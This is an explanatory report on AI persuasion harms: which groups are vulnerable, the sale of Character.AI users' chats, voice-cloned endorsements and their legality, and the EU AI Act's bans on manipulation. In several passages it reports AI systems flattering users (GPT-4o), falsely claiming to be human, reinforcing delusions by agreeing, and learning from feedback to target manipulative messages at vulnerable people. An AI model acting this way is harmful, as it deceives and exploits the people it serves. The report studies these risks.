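In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o that had unintentionally made it excessively flattering. The company later said that training on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings had probably contributed, which suggests that user ratings can push a commercial model towards flattery. However, GPT-4o was flattering people in general, and they complained within days. If it had flattered only 2% of its users, and those users had enjoyed it, OpenAI might have received hardly any complaints.

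### Losing more without being easier to fool

A group can suffer more harm than others even if it is no easier to persuade. A person's average loss depends on three things:

average loss = number of attempts × chance that each attempt works × loss when one works

Suppose scammers send a 30-year-old woman and her grandfather ten messages each a year, and each message has a 1% chance of working. A successful scam would cost her $500 and him $5,000, because he has more savings. On average, she loses $50 a year and he loses $500, although he is just as good at spotting scams.

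Fraud figures and surveys can show who loses money and who uses chatbots. Researchers would have to send the same messages to different groups to find out who is easier to persuade. They would also need to send generic messages to see what tailoring adds in each group.

### Children and teenagers

In a Gallup survey of more than 16,000 people aged 15 to 22 in 16 countries, about 68% had asked AI for advice and 33% had used it as a companion (Gault, 2026, *Massive New Study Shows How Young People Feel About AI Companions*).

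Young people who used AI as a friend reported more loneliness. Gallup's researchers say they can't tell whether loneliness leads young people to AI, whether AI affects their social lives, or whether something else explains the link. Most of these users have at least one strong in-person friendship. About 93% of all the young people surveyed had one, so even if everyone without one used AI as a friend, nearly four in five of these users would still have one.

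Many young people also confide in their AI companions. Young Life, a Christian youth organisation, surveyed adolescents and young adults in 11 countries. More than a third had an AI companion, and most of those who did found it easier to confide in than some of their friends or relatives, according to Crossmap News' *Global study finds a third of young people have an AI companion* (2026). A company could tailor its messages to young people using what they confide. But neither survey measured whether young people do what their companions suggest.

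Companion apps can also mislead users about what they are talking to. In November 2026 the law scholar Andelka Phillips reported in *The Ticker Tape* on asking several companion chatbots whether they were human. Two characters on Character.AI and chatbots on three other apps said they were, though another chatbot on one of those three apps said it was "not quite human". Pi said it was an AI. Some of the chatbots were playing characters, including Oscar Wilde. Many adults would take a claim to be human as part of the game, but a 12-year-old might not. These few conversations can't show how often chatbots make such claims.

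A chatbot that influences a child badly can do severe harm. Parents and lawmakers have alleged that Character.AI's chatbots encouraged sexual conversations and discussions of self-harm with minors, as Giella reports in *List of States Sounding Alarm on AI Company Selling Kids' Data*. In 2025 the company stopped under-18s from having open-ended conversations with its characters. OpenAI's policy of not showing adverts to users it identifies as under 18 also reduces their exposure, but it is not evidence of how persuasive those adverts would be.

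No known experiment has tested whether tailored AI messages persuade children or teenagers more than generic messages do, or whether tailored messages work better on minors than on adults. The experiments on manipulative farewells from companion apps used adults. Researchers have an ethical reason not to manipulate children, but they could test how tailored messages affect harmless choices, such as which of two free books to read.

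### Older people

Older Americans report losing more money to online fraud than younger ones. People of all ages reported losses of $20.9 billion to the FBI in 2025. Those aged 60 and over reported $7.7 billion of this, compared with $4.6 billion for people in their thirties and forties, according to AARP, an American organisation for older people.

These figures cover all kinds of online fraud, most of which the FBI doesn't attribute to AI. Its report included a section on AI for the first time, with 22,364 complaints and nearly $893 million in losses, according to HSToday's *Cryptocurrency, AI and Cyber Scams Cost U.S. Almost $21 Billion in 2025*. That is about 4% of all reported losses and roughly $40,000 per complaint. The true total is probably higher, because victims often can't tell whether a scammer used AI. But some of those scams might have worked without it.

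Much of the age gap in losses could come from older people having more savings. Someone who has saved for retirement for forty years can lose far more to a fake investment than someone who has just started work. Investment fraud was the costliest kind in 2025, at $8.6 billion, compared with $2.1 billion for fake technical support and $929 million for romance scams, according to the FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center (IC3).

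The age gap looks much smaller when measured in complaints instead of dollars. In the National Consumers League's *New Report* on the scams of 2025, people aged 65 and over made 22% of complaints and people aged 26 to 35 made 21%. Americans aged 65 and over make up a little less than a quarter of all adults, so their share of complaints roughly matches their share of the adult population. This doesn't prove that the two age groups are equally easy to fool, because scammers may contact them at different rates and some victims don't complain.

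*Bridging the Protection Gap* (Herrera, Van Sickle and Podhradsky, 2024) reviews why older people might be more susceptible to fraud. Some have failing memories, little experience with technology, or few people to ask for help. Older people are also attractive targets because many have savings and may be too ashamed to report a fraud.

The researchers describe an invented case in which Janet, a recent widow, joins online groups for bereaved people and meets Sam, an AI-made persona who says he has lost his wife. Sam reflects her grief back to her, moves their conversations to private calls and eventually asks for money to finish a building project. Janet becomes suspicious and searches the internet for copies of his photographs, but finds none because they weren't taken from a real person's online photos. Her friends think the pictures look real but warn her to be careful, and she sends the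 money anyway.

Sam exploits Janet's grief, and a 40-year-old widow could be vulnerable in the same way. Age matters here partly because older people are more likely to have lost a husband or wife. The researchers invented the case to think through possible defences, so it can't show how often such a scam would succeed. No known experiment has compared tailored and generic AI messages specifically among older people.

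### People in distress

Distress could make people easier to persuade, but it could also make them more cautious. Meguellati and colleagues suggested the latter about neurotic people who saw phone adverts written for them. A sender who recognises that someone is anxious may still not know how to persuade them.

Amat-Lefort, Yazan and colleagues (2026), in *Who Trusts AI with Their Emotions?*, surveyed 1,343 AI users in seven countries. Among better-educated and higher-income users, trust in the AI helped explain how often they turned to it for emotional support. Among older and poorer users, trust made no clear difference, and use depended on practical benefits, such as being able to talk at any hour without being judged. The widower might therefore talk to a chatbot at three in the morning because nobody else is awake, even if he doesn't particularly trust it.

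So a warning that lowers trust in a chatbot might not stop such people from using it. But participants answered the survey only once, and it relied on their own reports of how often they used AI. It also didn't measure whether they followed a chatbot's advice, and someone could use one every night while ignoring its suggestions.

Amat-Lefort and colleagues cite a large randomised trial in which up to 79% of participants followed a chatbot's advice after a single 20-minute conversation, even on serious, hard-to-reverse decisions. Two to three weeks later, following the advice had not measurably improved their wellbeing. The 79% figure suggests that people in general readily follow chatbots' advice, but it isn't evidence that distressed people do so more readily than others.

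However, bad advice can do more damage to distressed people, even if they are no more easily persuaded than anyone else. Amat-Lefort and colleagues also cite research in which language models reinforced delusional thinking by agreeing with the user. If a chatbot agrees with someone that they no longer need their medication, they could become seriously ill.

No known experiment has tested whether tailored AI messages work better on people who are bereaved, lonely or short of sleep than on other people. Researchers could begin to test this by adding a few questions about loneliness and recent loss to an experiment like the one on sponsored books. They would need a large sample, because detecting a difference in the effect between two equal-sized groups takes about four times as many people as detecting an overall effect of the same size. The results would also not show that loneliness caused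 any difference, since lonely people may differ from others in other ways.

### People with money or gambling problems

Fraud totals understate the harm to poor people because they count dollars. A $500 loss may be a nuisance to someone with $50,000 in savings but leave someone with $600 unable to pay the rent. People with little money also can't lose much at once, so even frequent fraud against them would add little to the FBI's total.

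People reveal their money problems to chatbots when they ask for help with them. Someone might ask how to make $40 last until Friday or which bill they can safely pay late. A lender could use that information to offer an expensive loan when the person is least able to compare prices. The chatbot could also use it to help the person by suggesting free debt advice.

The problem that Williams and colleagues studied can arise in gambling. Suppose that 5 of a betting company's 100 customers have a gambling problem. A message saying "Win it back tonight" leads each of them to bet an extra $40, while the other 95 find it annoying and bet $4 less each. Sending the message to everyone reduces total betting by $180, but sending it only to the five increases it by $200. A system that chose messages based on how much people bet in response would learn to send it to those five. It could identify them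 from their late-night bets and repeated deposits, without a label for problem gambling.

These numbers are invented, and real customers might respond differently. No known experiment has tested tailored AI messages on people with gambling problems or serious debts. Akbulut and colleagues' study of investment choices showed that a chatbot can change financial decisions, but it used small bonuses from the researchers, which are a poor guide to how people behave when they are desperate to recover their own money.

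### What happened to Character.AI's chats

When a chatbot company fails, its users' private conversations can be sold. Character.AI filed for bankruptcy in October 2026 and put its platform up for sale, including users' chat histories. The sale covered more than 21 million US accounts, over 2.1 million of them registered to minors, according to the California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Opposes Asset Sale of Character.AI Amid Child Safety Concerns* (2026).

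The chats record many of the temporary states that can make people vulnerable. Users had discussed self-harm, eating disorders and suicidal thoughts, sometimes with characters presented as therapists or doctors. The Illinois Attorney General's *Attorney General Raoul Challenges Plan to Auction Off Character.AI Users’ Private Chats* (2026) adds that the company had linked each chat to the user's profile and internet address, and had given risk scores to users it flagged. A dishonest buyer could use those scores to find people in distress. The scores could also outlast the distress, so someone who was suicidal at 19 might still be flagged at 25.

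Character.AI users had reason to think their chats would stay private. The company's privacy policy said it did not sell personal information "for monetary consideration", Constantin (2026) reports in *Character.AI ‘promised users they would never sell’ data, AGs say*. According to a US Justice Department filing described by Smalley (2026) in *DOJ raises privacy concerns over potential sale of Character.AI chats*, the chatbot told users who asked that it wouldn't share their conversations without permission. The department called the policy "ambiguous" and thought it allowed the company to sell at least some chats. It also said customers typically spent two hours a day on the platform.

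Forty-two attorneys general objected to the sale in November. They said the buyer would not have to follow the existing privacy policy or delete data when users asked, and could pass the data on to others. By then, the bankruptcy court had, at Oregon's request, appointed an independent monitor to review the sale, according to the Oregon Department of Justice's *Keeping Kids Safe* (2026).

On 2 December the company announced that Smirks and Pangs Acquisition had won the auction for the platform. The firm, formed less than three weeks earlier with backing from a New York investment company, had bid more than $32 million. In *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026), the company denied selling information to a data buyer. It said that user information would move with the platform so that people could keep their accounts, characters and chat histories,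 and that the buyer would maintain its privacy standards. The accounts and data of under-18s would not move.

Leaving out children's data answers one of the states' main objections, but how well it protects children depends on how well the company knows its users' ages. A 15-year-old who claimed to be 20 when signing up could still have their chats transferred. Adults' chats would also be transferred, including those of people who had used the service while grieving or suicidal. There is no public evidence that the buyer plans to use the chats for advertising. As of 5 December, the sale still needed the court's approval, with a hearing due on 7 and 8 December.

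## How are public figures' voices cloned for endorsements, and when is it lawful?

Software can copy a famous person's voice from a short recording, and most listeners can't reliably tell the copy from the real thing. Using such a copy in an advert without permission is often unlawful. Legal protection varies from place to place, though, and the people behind fake adverts are hard to find.

A *voice clone* is synthetic speech that sounds like a particular real person. Suppose the sleep-aid company wants to advertise in the voice of a radio presenter whose late-night programme the widower and his wife used to enjoy. Under US law, whether this is lawful depends mainly on the presenter's consent.

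| What the company does | Usual position in the US |
|---|---|
| Uses a licensed clone to read one advert | Lawful within the terms of the contract |
| Uses a licensed clone that names each listener's local chemist | Lawful if the contract covers all the versions |
| Clones the presenter without permission | Often unlawful, under state law, federal law or both |
| Hires an imitator, or generates a soundalike | Often unlawful if the voice is well known and the imitation is deliberate |
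| Invents a voice that resembles nobody in particular | Lawful, though some adverts need a disclosure |

### From a recording to a voice

Older cloning systems adjust an existing speech model using recordings of one person, from a few seconds to about five minutes long. *Voice Cloning* (2025), a survey of the field, contrasts these with "zero-shot" systems, which need no further training. A component called a speaker encoder (E) turns a short clip into a list of numbers describing how the person sounds, and a speech model (G) reads any text in that voice:

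e = E(recording)

speech = G(text, e)

The person need never have said the words in the text. Interviews and podcasts supply plenty of recordings of public figures.

The numbers also make it possible to measure how alike two voices are, by treating each list as an arrow and calculating the cosine of the angle between them:

similarity = (e₁ · e₂) / (|e₁| |e₂|)

In *People are poorly equipped to detect AI-powered voice clones*, Barrington, Cooper and Farid (2025) represented the voices of 220 speakers as lists of 192 numbers and used these to match each speaker with the most similar other speaker. The average similarity between a speaker and their match was 0.6, where 1 means that the two lists, treated as arrows, point the same way.

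### Can listeners tell?

Researchers have asked listeners whether a voice is real and whether two recordings come from the same person. Barrington and colleagues asked both questions, using clones of ordinary Americans' voices made with ElevenLabs, a commercial service. Lavan, Irvine and colleagues also used ElevenLabs clones in *Voice clones sound realistic but not (yet) hyperrealistic* (2025), and asked whether each voice was human. In November 2026, Tang and Groh's *VIPBench* tested clones of 100 American public figures' voices, made with technology from another company, Cartesia.

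| Test | Listeners | Answer counted | Clones | Real voices |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Barrington and colleagues | 300 | "Real" | 39% | 67% |
| Lavan and colleagues, clones and real voices | 50 | "Human" | 58% | 62% |
| Lavan and colleagues, with invented AI voices added | 50 | "Human" | 70% | 72% |
| Barrington and colleagues | 304 | "Same person" (median listener) | 83% | 100% |
| Tang and Groh | 1,290 | "Same person" | 59% | 69% |

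In the last two rows, listeners compared a real recording with either a clone or another real recording of the same person.

Listeners in Lavan and colleagues' study could barely tell clones from real people, while those in Barrington and colleagues' study did somewhat better than chance. This may be partly because Lavan and colleagues removed breaths and background noise from every recording, which took away some signs that a voice was human. Barrington and colleagues found that longer clips were easier to judge, and their clips averaged only about five seconds.

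Even listeners who do better than chance would wrongly suspect many real voices. Suppose one in ten of the voices someone hears in adverts is a clone, and the person judges them as accurately as Barrington and colleagues' listeners did. Out of 1,000 voices, the person would correctly suspect 61 of the 100 clones and wrongly suspect 293 of the 900 real voices, so only about one suspicion in six would be right.

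Tang and Groh found that listeners thought a clone and its source were different people in 41% of responses. Listeners made the same mistake about two real recordings of one person in 31% of responses, so cloning added only ten percentage points, and the 41% figure alone can make the clones seem worse than they were. People's voices change between interviews, and listeners often take the change for a different speaker.

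These listeners also rarely recognised the public figures. Offered four names or "I don't know", they picked the right name in only about 22% of trials. A fake endorsement can usually show the star's face and print the name, so the voice only has to be close enough not to raise doubts. Fans might catch a bad clone more easily, but earlier research found that people who know a voice are more forgiving of differences between recordings.

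Two smaller studies reported even worse detection. In *Can You Tell It's AI?* (Bhatti, Ahtisham and colleagues, 2026), 22 people classified 16 clips of scam calls as human or AI and were right 37.5% of the time. The AI voices were stock voices, not clones, and most listeners took five of the eight human recordings for AI. The human speakers may have sounded artificial because they were reading scripts with the "ums" written in. In *I Hear, Therefore I Trust* (Erscoi and Kinnunen, 2026), 47 people marked the suspicious parts of 20 recordings and detected fully synthetic speech at below-chance levels. However, anything a listener left unmarked counted as authentic, so a cautious listener would miss a lot. The same people rated the voice quality of real and synthetic speech differently, so they seem to have heard something odd without concluding that it was fake.

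### One star and thousands of shops

With a star's permission, a company can use a clone to make adverts that the star would not have time to record. The best-known example is Cadbury's 2021 campaign in India for Diwali, when many families buy gifts. The Bollywood actor Shah Rukh Khan was already the brand's ambassador and took part in the campaign, according to WPP's *Ogilvy and Wavemaker* (2022). The advertising agencies used machine learning to recreate his face and voice, so he appeared to recommend small shops by name.

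Wavemaker, one of those agencies, says the campaign covered more than 2,500 shop owners in over 500 postal areas, while its parent company, WPP, says it covered more than 2,000 shops. People on Facebook and YouTube saw versions naming shops near them. AdForum, an advertising industry site, says shop owners could also make their own version.

The advertiser needed only the viewer's location to tailor the adverts this way. It can check which shoe shop is nearest to a person, but not what their personality is.

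The evidence that the campaign worked is poor. Rephrase.ai, the company that supplied the cloning technology, says in *Marketing Campaigns* that sales of Cadbury's gift boxes grew by 29% over Diwali. AdForum's entry gives 35% "business growth", without saying what grew. Neither source compares places that got the adverts with places that didn't, and India's shops were recovering from the pandemic. Rephrase.ai also reports that Diwali sales across the country rose by 74% and credits the campaign with helping. A chocolate advert can't plausibly explain much of that rise, and if trade in general grew so fast, one brand's sales might have risen by 29% without the campaign. To measure the effect of tailoring, Cadbury could have shown some viewers the same film with Khan recommending "your local shops".

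Khan's consent made the campaign lawful with respect to his own rights, but he can't have known much about 2,000 shops. A viewer who heard him name a local electronics shop might have thought he was vouching for it. A shop owner free to write anything could also have made him say something he would never have agreed to, so a licence for this kind of campaign has to specify who may write the script.

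In New York, anyone who makes a digital replica of a fashion model's face, body or voice needs clear written consent, separate from the model's contract with an agency. The consent must cover the purpose, the pay and how long the replica will be used, according to the law firm Cowan, Liebowitz & Latman (2026).

### Fake endorsements

Fraudsters use public figures' likenesses without a licence. Fortune (2025) reports that in 2025 they used AI-generated videos of Abby Joseph Cohen, an investment strategist long associated with Goldman Sachs, in Instagram adverts that led people into fraudulent WhatsApp groups. Da Costa reports in *Mark Cuban Accuses Facebook of Running AI Deepfake Scams* that the businessman has accused Facebook of running adverts in which a fake version of him promotes diabetes products.

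Losses from such adverts are hard to isolate, because the FBI's totals cover online fraud of every kind. One well-documented case comes from leaked files that the Guardian and other news organisations reported on in March 2025. Call centres in Georgia had taken about $35 million from more than 6,000 people in Britain, Canada and elsewhere, using lures that included fake videos of the British consumer champion Martin Lewis. But some victims had responded to other adverts, and fraudsters then spent weeks persuading victims by telephone, so the clone may have done no more than get someone to leave a phone number.

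Platforms earn money from these adverts too. In November 2025 Reuters reported on internal documents in which Meta projected that about 10% of its 2024 revenue, or $16 billion, would come from adverts for scams and banned goods. Meta also estimated that its users saw 15 billion scam adverts a day, and it charged some suspected rogue advertisers a premium, according to The Pulitzer Prizes' *Jeff Horwitz and Engen Tham of Reuters*. Nobody has published how much of the $16 billion involves fake celebrities. Meta called the revenue estimate rough and too inclusive, and its spokesman said users' reports of scam adverts had fallen by well over 50% in 15 months.

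A premium makes fraud more expensive, which should deter some fraudsters, but it also means that the platform earns more from each suspicious advert it keeps. Rhode Island sued Meta in state court on 22 October 2026 over its alleged tolerance of scam advertising (Horwitz and Paul, 2026, *Rhode Island Sues Meta Over Alleged Tolerance for Scam Advertising*).

### Does a cloned endorsement sell?

Few experiments have tested how well such adverts work, and no known experiment isolates the effect of a celebrity's cloned voice. *Examining Consumer Appraisals of Deepfake Advertising and Disclosure* (Whittaker, Mulcahy and colleagues, 2026) reports three experiments in which people judged high-quality deepfake adverts much as they judged the originals. A good fake may therefore work about as well as the real advert, but the results don't show how much either would sell.

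Sunway University's *Tricked by Tech?* describes a study in which 142 young Malaysians watched an advert for the Maldives, first in its original form and then with celebrities' faces swapped in. Those who found the altered version vivid and trustworthy were more likely to imagine themselves in the Maldives. This is a correlation, and people who already wanted a beach holiday might have liked any version better. The study also did not test cloned voices.

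The evidence is a little stronger for a different use of cloning, in which the advertiser copies the *listener's* voice. In the *Digital Lyrebirds* experiments, people playing an investment game with an AI partner trusted it more when it spoke with a clone of their own voice. Research by the marketing scholar Kimberly Hyun and colleagues also found that voices resembling the listener's own are more persuasive. Hyun says in Nautilus' *The Dangers of AI Voice Clones* (2026) that resemblance matters most when people have no other information to judge by. Celebrities differ because listeners often recognise them and already have an opinion of them.

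If that is right, the sleep-aid company might do better with a voice slightly like the widower's than with a film star's. But a voice too much like his own might put him off, since Hyun expects that listeners would start to find such a close match creepy. Illinois, for example, requires written consent before a company collects a voiceprint, so Nautilus goes too far in suggesting that no regulations stop companies from keeping and reusing people's voice samples in this way.

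A direct test of a cloned endorsement would use the same script read by the celebrity, a clone of the celebrity's voice, an unknown actor and an invented AI voice. Researchers would randomly assign each listener to one voice and count purchases. The difference between the clone and the unknown actor would show how much the famous voice affected purchases.

### Midler, Waits and the imitators

American courts dealt with copied voices long before AI. In 1985 an advertising agency working for Ford asked the singer Bette Midler to perform one of her songs in a car commercial. When she refused, it hired one of her former backing singers and told her to sound as much like Midler as possible. The agency had permission to use the song, and the advert did not use Midler's name or picture. In *Midler v. Ford* (1988), a federal appeals court held that deliberately imitating a professional singer's widely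 known and distinctive voice to sell a product is unlawful in California. A jury later awarded her $400,000.

Tom Waits, who refused on principle to do commercials, won a similar case after Frito-Lay used a singer to imitate his raspy voice in a radio advert for Doritos. In *Waits v. Frito-Lay* (1992), the same appeals court upheld most of an award of more than $2 million and accepted that Waits could sue for *false endorsement* under the Lanham Act, the federal trademark law. Such a claim requires showing that consumers are likely to be confused about whether the person approved the product.

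These rulings matter for AI because neither advert contained a recording of the star, so a company can't avoid liability just by showing that its voice came from another actor. But the rulings protect only voices that are both distinctive and widely known, and a company can still dispute whether it meant to imitate the star. In 2024 OpenAI withdrew a ChatGPT voice called Sky after the actor Scarlett Johansson, who had declined to voice the product, objected that it sounded very much like her. OpenAI said that the voice belonged to another actor and that it had never meant to imitate Johansson, and no court ruled on the dispute.

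AI makes such disputes harder to settle, because software can blend voices in any proportion. Tang and Groh generated thousands of blends, each combining two public figures' voices. They played listeners a real recording of one of the two figures, then a blend, and asked whether both were the same person. Listeners said yes in 38% of responses, compared with 26% for a different real person and 59% for a full clone. There was no obvious point at which a blend stopped being somebody's voice.

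The law on endorsements is concerned with whom the audience thinks it is hearing, and a similarity score can't easily settle that. When Tang and Groh tested eleven speech models, the best accounted for 61% of the variation in listeners' judgements that any model could have explained, so a court would do better to ask listeners.

### A patchwork of American rights

Most claims over a cloned voice rest on the *right of publicity*, a person's right to control commercial use of their name, likeness or voice. State law governs this right, and 35 states had recognised it by 2020, according to *Explaining right of publicity* (Rijo, 2026). States differ on whether it covers voices or imitations, whether the person must be famous and whether it survives death.

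Tennessee's ELVIS Act, in force since July 2024, is one of the broadest laws protecting people's voices. It covers everyone's voice and expressly includes simulations. Someone can also be liable for distributing a tool whose main purpose is to produce people's voices or likenesses without authorisation. A general speech program with many legitimate uses would probably fall outside that rule, even if fraudsters also used it.

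*Lehrman v. Lovo* tested how older laws apply to AI voice cloning. Paul Lehrman and Linnea Sage, two voice actors, supplied recordings through an online marketplace after receiving assurances that the recordings' use would be limited. Lehrman later heard a podcast partly narrated by a copy of his voice. According to the law firm Fredrikson, the actors alleged that Lovo, an AI company, was selling clones of their voices to subscribers under false names.

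In July 2025 a federal court in New York let the actors pursue claims for breach of contract and under the state's publicity law. Lovo had argued that New York protected only dead people from digital replicas, because a recent amendment dealt specifically with replicas of the dead. According to Loeb & Loeb (2025), the court disagreed because the older law already covered living people and a voice clone is a recognisable representation of someone's identity. This early ruling didn't decide whether Lovo had broken the law.

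The court dismissed the trademark claims and most of the copyright claims. Copyright protects a particular recording, not the sound of a voice, and US law generally allows a new recording that imitates an old one. False endorsement also fitted the case poorly, because Lovo's customers were buying voices with made-up names, whereas Doritos customers might well have thought that Waits approved of the crisps. The US has no general federal right of publicity, and not every state has its own, as the National Law Review points out. A little-known actor can therefore have a good claim in New York and a weak one elsewhere.

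The NO FAKES Act would give every individual a federal right to control digital replicas of their voice and visual likeness, and make people and companies liable for producing or distributing unauthorised ones, according to *Senate Committee Advances Bill to Protect Name, Image, Likeness and Voice* (Donaldson, 2026). A platform could be liable if it knew that a replica was unauthorised. The bill would exclude some uses protected by the constitutional right to free speech, and override future state laws on replicas, according to Piracy Monitor.

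The Senate Judiciary Committee unanimously approved the bill, with a substitute text, on 18 June 2026. That is the last step recorded in LegiScan's *NO FAKES Act of 2026* (2026), and the bill still has to pass the full Senate and the House of Representatives. If it doesn't pass before this Congress ends in early January 2027, its sponsors will have to introduce it again. Despite the unanimous vote, three Republican senators raised free-speech concerns and a Democrat questioned the duties the bill places on platforms, according to Cogent Strategies' *Your Face, Your Voice, Your Right*.

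### Performers who don't exist

A company can avoid all these claims by inventing a performer whose face and voice resemble no real person. New York's law allows these *synthetic performers*, but since 9 June 2026, anyone who produces an advert there and knows that it contains one must conspicuously disclose it. The penalty is $1,000 for a first violation and $5,000 for each later one. The law exempts audio adverts, so the sleep-aid company could use an invented voice on the radio without disclosing it.

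An official at the National Advertising Division, the US advertising industry's self-regulatory body, told MediaPost in *As Fake AI Influencers Grow, NAD Takes Notice* (2026) that a virtual persona can't have used a product or experienced its benefits. An invented widow who says the tablets helped her sleep would therefore be making a false claim, even if the ad carried a label.

When listeners in a study by Lavan and colleagues heard both cloned and invented voices, they took the clones for human 70% of the time and the invented voices 39% of the time. An advertiser who wants the most natural voice therefore has some reason to clone a real person's voice and to pay for permission.

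### Britain and Denmark

English law gives people no general right to their own image or voice. A celebrity can sue for *passing off*, which requires a reputation with commercial value, a misrepresentation to the public and resulting damage. The racing driver Eddie Irvine won such a case in 2002 after a radio station doctored a photograph of him so that he appeared to be listening to the station. Rihanna won another against Topshop over a T-shirt because the circumstances made buyers likely to think she had approved it, and the Court of Appeal upheld the judgment in 2015.

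Claims over voices have less support in the case law. In 1959 the actor Alastair Sim tried to stop Heinz from using an imitation of his voice to advertise baked beans, and the Court of Appeal refused a temporary ban without finally deciding whether passing off could protect a voice. A modern court might well side with a star whose cloned voice appeared to recommend a sleeping tablet. An unknown voice actor would struggle to win, because the public can't be misled about an endorsement from someone it has never heard of.

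In 2025, Denmark's government proposed amending the copyright act so that anyone, famous or not, could object when somebody publishes a realistic digital imitation of their appearance or voice without consent. The protection would last until 50 years after death, with exceptions for satire and parody. The government originally planned for it to take effect on 31 March 2026. People wouldn't have to show that the public was confused or that their voice had commercial value, the two requirements that make passing off useless to most of them.

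### Rights that are hard to use

Legal rights over a voice are of little use against someone who can't be found. Midler and Waits could sue large companies that were easy to find and able to pay damages. But the person behind a fake Mark Cuban endorsement may be abroad, using a stolen advertising account, and can upload a new version after a platform removes the old one.

Barrington and colleagues describe an election case in which the person responsible could be traced. In January 2024, tens of thousands of Democratic voters in New Hampshire received a call in which a clone of President Biden's voice told them not to vote in the primary. The man who made the audio was paid $150. Investigators identified the political consultant behind the call, Steven Kramer, and regulators fined him $6 million, though a jury later acquitted him of criminal charges.

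A fine deters a fraudster only if the fine multiplied by the chance of having to pay it exceeds the expected profit. A $6 million fine would deter someone who expects to make $100,000 from a fake endorsement only if that chance was above about 1.7%, and an anonymous fraudster abroad may reasonably think it is lower. Rhode Island's lawsuit and the platform rules in the NO FAKES Act could therefore matter more than another law against fraudsters, whose conduct is already illegal.

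### What remains lawful

A company can lawfully license a clone of a public figure's voice and have it address every customer by name, provided that the contract allows it and the claims are true. It can also use an invented voice, or hire an actor who happens to sound a little like a celebrity, as long as it doesn't exploit the resemblance. Comedians and journalists can often imitate public figures because the laws make exceptions for parody, news and commentary, but those exceptions may not protect an advertiser who calls a fake endorsement a joke.

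Other uses remain lawful only because of gaps in the law. A company may face no publicity claim if it clones the voice of a little-known person in a state that doesn't recognise a right of publicity. Protection for the dead is also patchy. New York's right of publicity for the dead mainly covers performers and others whose voices had commercial value, so it would probably not stop the sleep-aid company from cloning the widower's wife's voice from her old voicemail greeting and using the clone to tell him to get some rest.

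## Which forms of AI persuasion are legal but harmful?

In the EU, the US and the UK, a company can generally set up its chatbot to praise one product and talk down the others, as long as it doesn't mislead customers. Companies can often fit adverts to a person's mood, and a companion app can send an adult messages begging them not to leave. The EU bans manipulative AI only when it is likely to cause significant harm, so the ban may not cover a practice that costs millions of people a few euros each.

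We can call a practice "legal but harmful" only if there is evidence that it harms people and no rule forbids it. We also need to ask whether anyone can enforce existing rules. Fake celebrity endorsements are harmful but mostly illegal already, so the problem is enforcement. Practices that seem sinister but have never been shown to hurt anyone need research first.

Influence does not always cause harm. If a chatbot steers a reader from one good thriller to another, the reader loses little money, though Akbulut and colleagues would count any manipulation involved as a process harm.

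### The EU's ban on manipulative AI

Article 5 of the EU's AI Act has applied since 2 February 2025, according to *Prohibited practices*, a page from the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur. The article contains two bans on harmful persuasion. A company breaks a ban only if it meets every condition in that ban's column.

| Condition | Manipulation: Article 5(1)(a) | Exploitation: Article 5(1)(b) |
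|---|---|---|
| Method | Subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques | Exploiting a vulnerability due to age, disability or a specific social or economic situation |
| Effect on behaviour | Materially distorts it by appreciably impairing someone's ability to make an informed decision | Materially distorts it |
| Harm | Significant harm, actual or reasonably likely | Significant harm, actual or reasonably likely |

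The European Commission explained these conditions in guidelines published in February 2025. The guidelines are not binding, and the EU's Court of Justice has the final say (European Commission, *Commission publishes the Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence (AI) practices*, 2025). Fines can reach €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, so the Commission thinks authorities should interpret the bans narrowly.

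The Commission holds that a system can break the rule without anyone intending to manipulate, even though the rule uses the word "purposefully". The system may learn manipulative techniques from its training data or from human feedback, as the models trained by Williams and colleagues did. A company has a defence if the manipulation was incidental and the company took proper precautions. The Commission's examples of manipulation include highly persuasive messages tailored to someone's personal data, if they influence the person to the point of significant harm.

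**Distortion.** The influence must be substantial, but an authority can act before anyone's behaviour has changed. The authority normally considers the average member of the affected group. If the messages are so closely tailored that the average is of little use, it can consider particular individuals instead.

The book experiment would be good evidence that a chatbot changed behaviour, since people chose sponsored books three times as often as chance would predict. But a good salesperson can also change what people buy, so an authority would still have to show that the chatbot seriously weakened people's ability to make an informed choice.

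The second ban covers only the vulnerabilities it lists. The Commission includes some temporary situations, such as unemployment and heavy debt, but excludes loneliness because anyone can experience it. The widower's age doesn't bring him under this ban unless the sleep-aid company exploits a weakness due to age as well as his loneliness. The first ban could still apply, but a breach is harder to prove because the authority must show that the company impaired his ability to make an informed decision.

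Significant harm can be physical, psychological or financial. The Commission considers how severe and lasting the harm is, how many people it affects, whether it accumulates and how vulnerable the victims are. An AI companion that makes users dependent and contributes to suicidal behaviour could qualify, but one that only uses a human-like manner to keep people interested would not.

The Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* concludes that these conditions set a high threshold and leave a lot to subjective judgement. Its example is automated political targeting, which could significantly affect citizens without causing them significant harm under Article 5.

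### €9 each from 800,000 people

Suppose 2 million people in the EU ask the sleep-aid company's chatbot which tablet to buy. Without its influence, 20% would choose the company's own brand. The chatbot raises that to 60% by describing rival tablets blandly and dwelling on their side effects. This is about the same effect as in the book experiment. The company's tablet works no better than the others and costs €9 more.

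total loss = people × extra share who buy × loss per buyer

= 2,000,000 × 0.40 × €9 = €7.2 million

The company is using an AI system, and an authority could argue that the one-sided descriptions are manipulative and distort people's decisions. The case would probably fail on harm, because few people would call a €9 loss significant. The Commission considers the number of people affected, but it also writes that the individual effects "should be always material and significant in each case". The most natural reading is that large numbers can decide a borderline case but can't make a trivial loss significant.

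If the same chatbot tricked one pensioner out of €20,000, it would probably meet the harm condition, although the total loss would be 360 times smaller.

Some changes to the example could alter the result. A customer who buys the tablets every month loses €108 a year, and the Commission considers cumulative effects. The loss would also matter more to someone who can barely pay the rent. If the chatbot hid that the tablets make some drivers drowsy, the likely harm would be physical and could easily be significant.

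Before the Act became law, the Future of Life Institute (2022), a campaign group, asked lawmakers to add harm to society to the ban. The final text of the first ban covers harm to groups as well as individuals, but the Commission reads it as still requiring a significant effect on each person. Akbulut and colleagues think small harms to individuals may add up to large-scale harm to society, which is one reason they measured effects well below the Act's threshold.

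Losses can be spread thinly across many people. In its impact assessment for a proposed consumer law, the European Commission estimates that the law could prevent €13.7 billion of harm a year, including the value of lost time, according to *The EU Promises Digital Fairness* (Domínguez de Olazábal, 2026). That is about €30 for each of the EU's roughly 450 million people. Most of that harm is unrelated to AI persuasion, since the proposal also covers matters such as subscriptions and video games.

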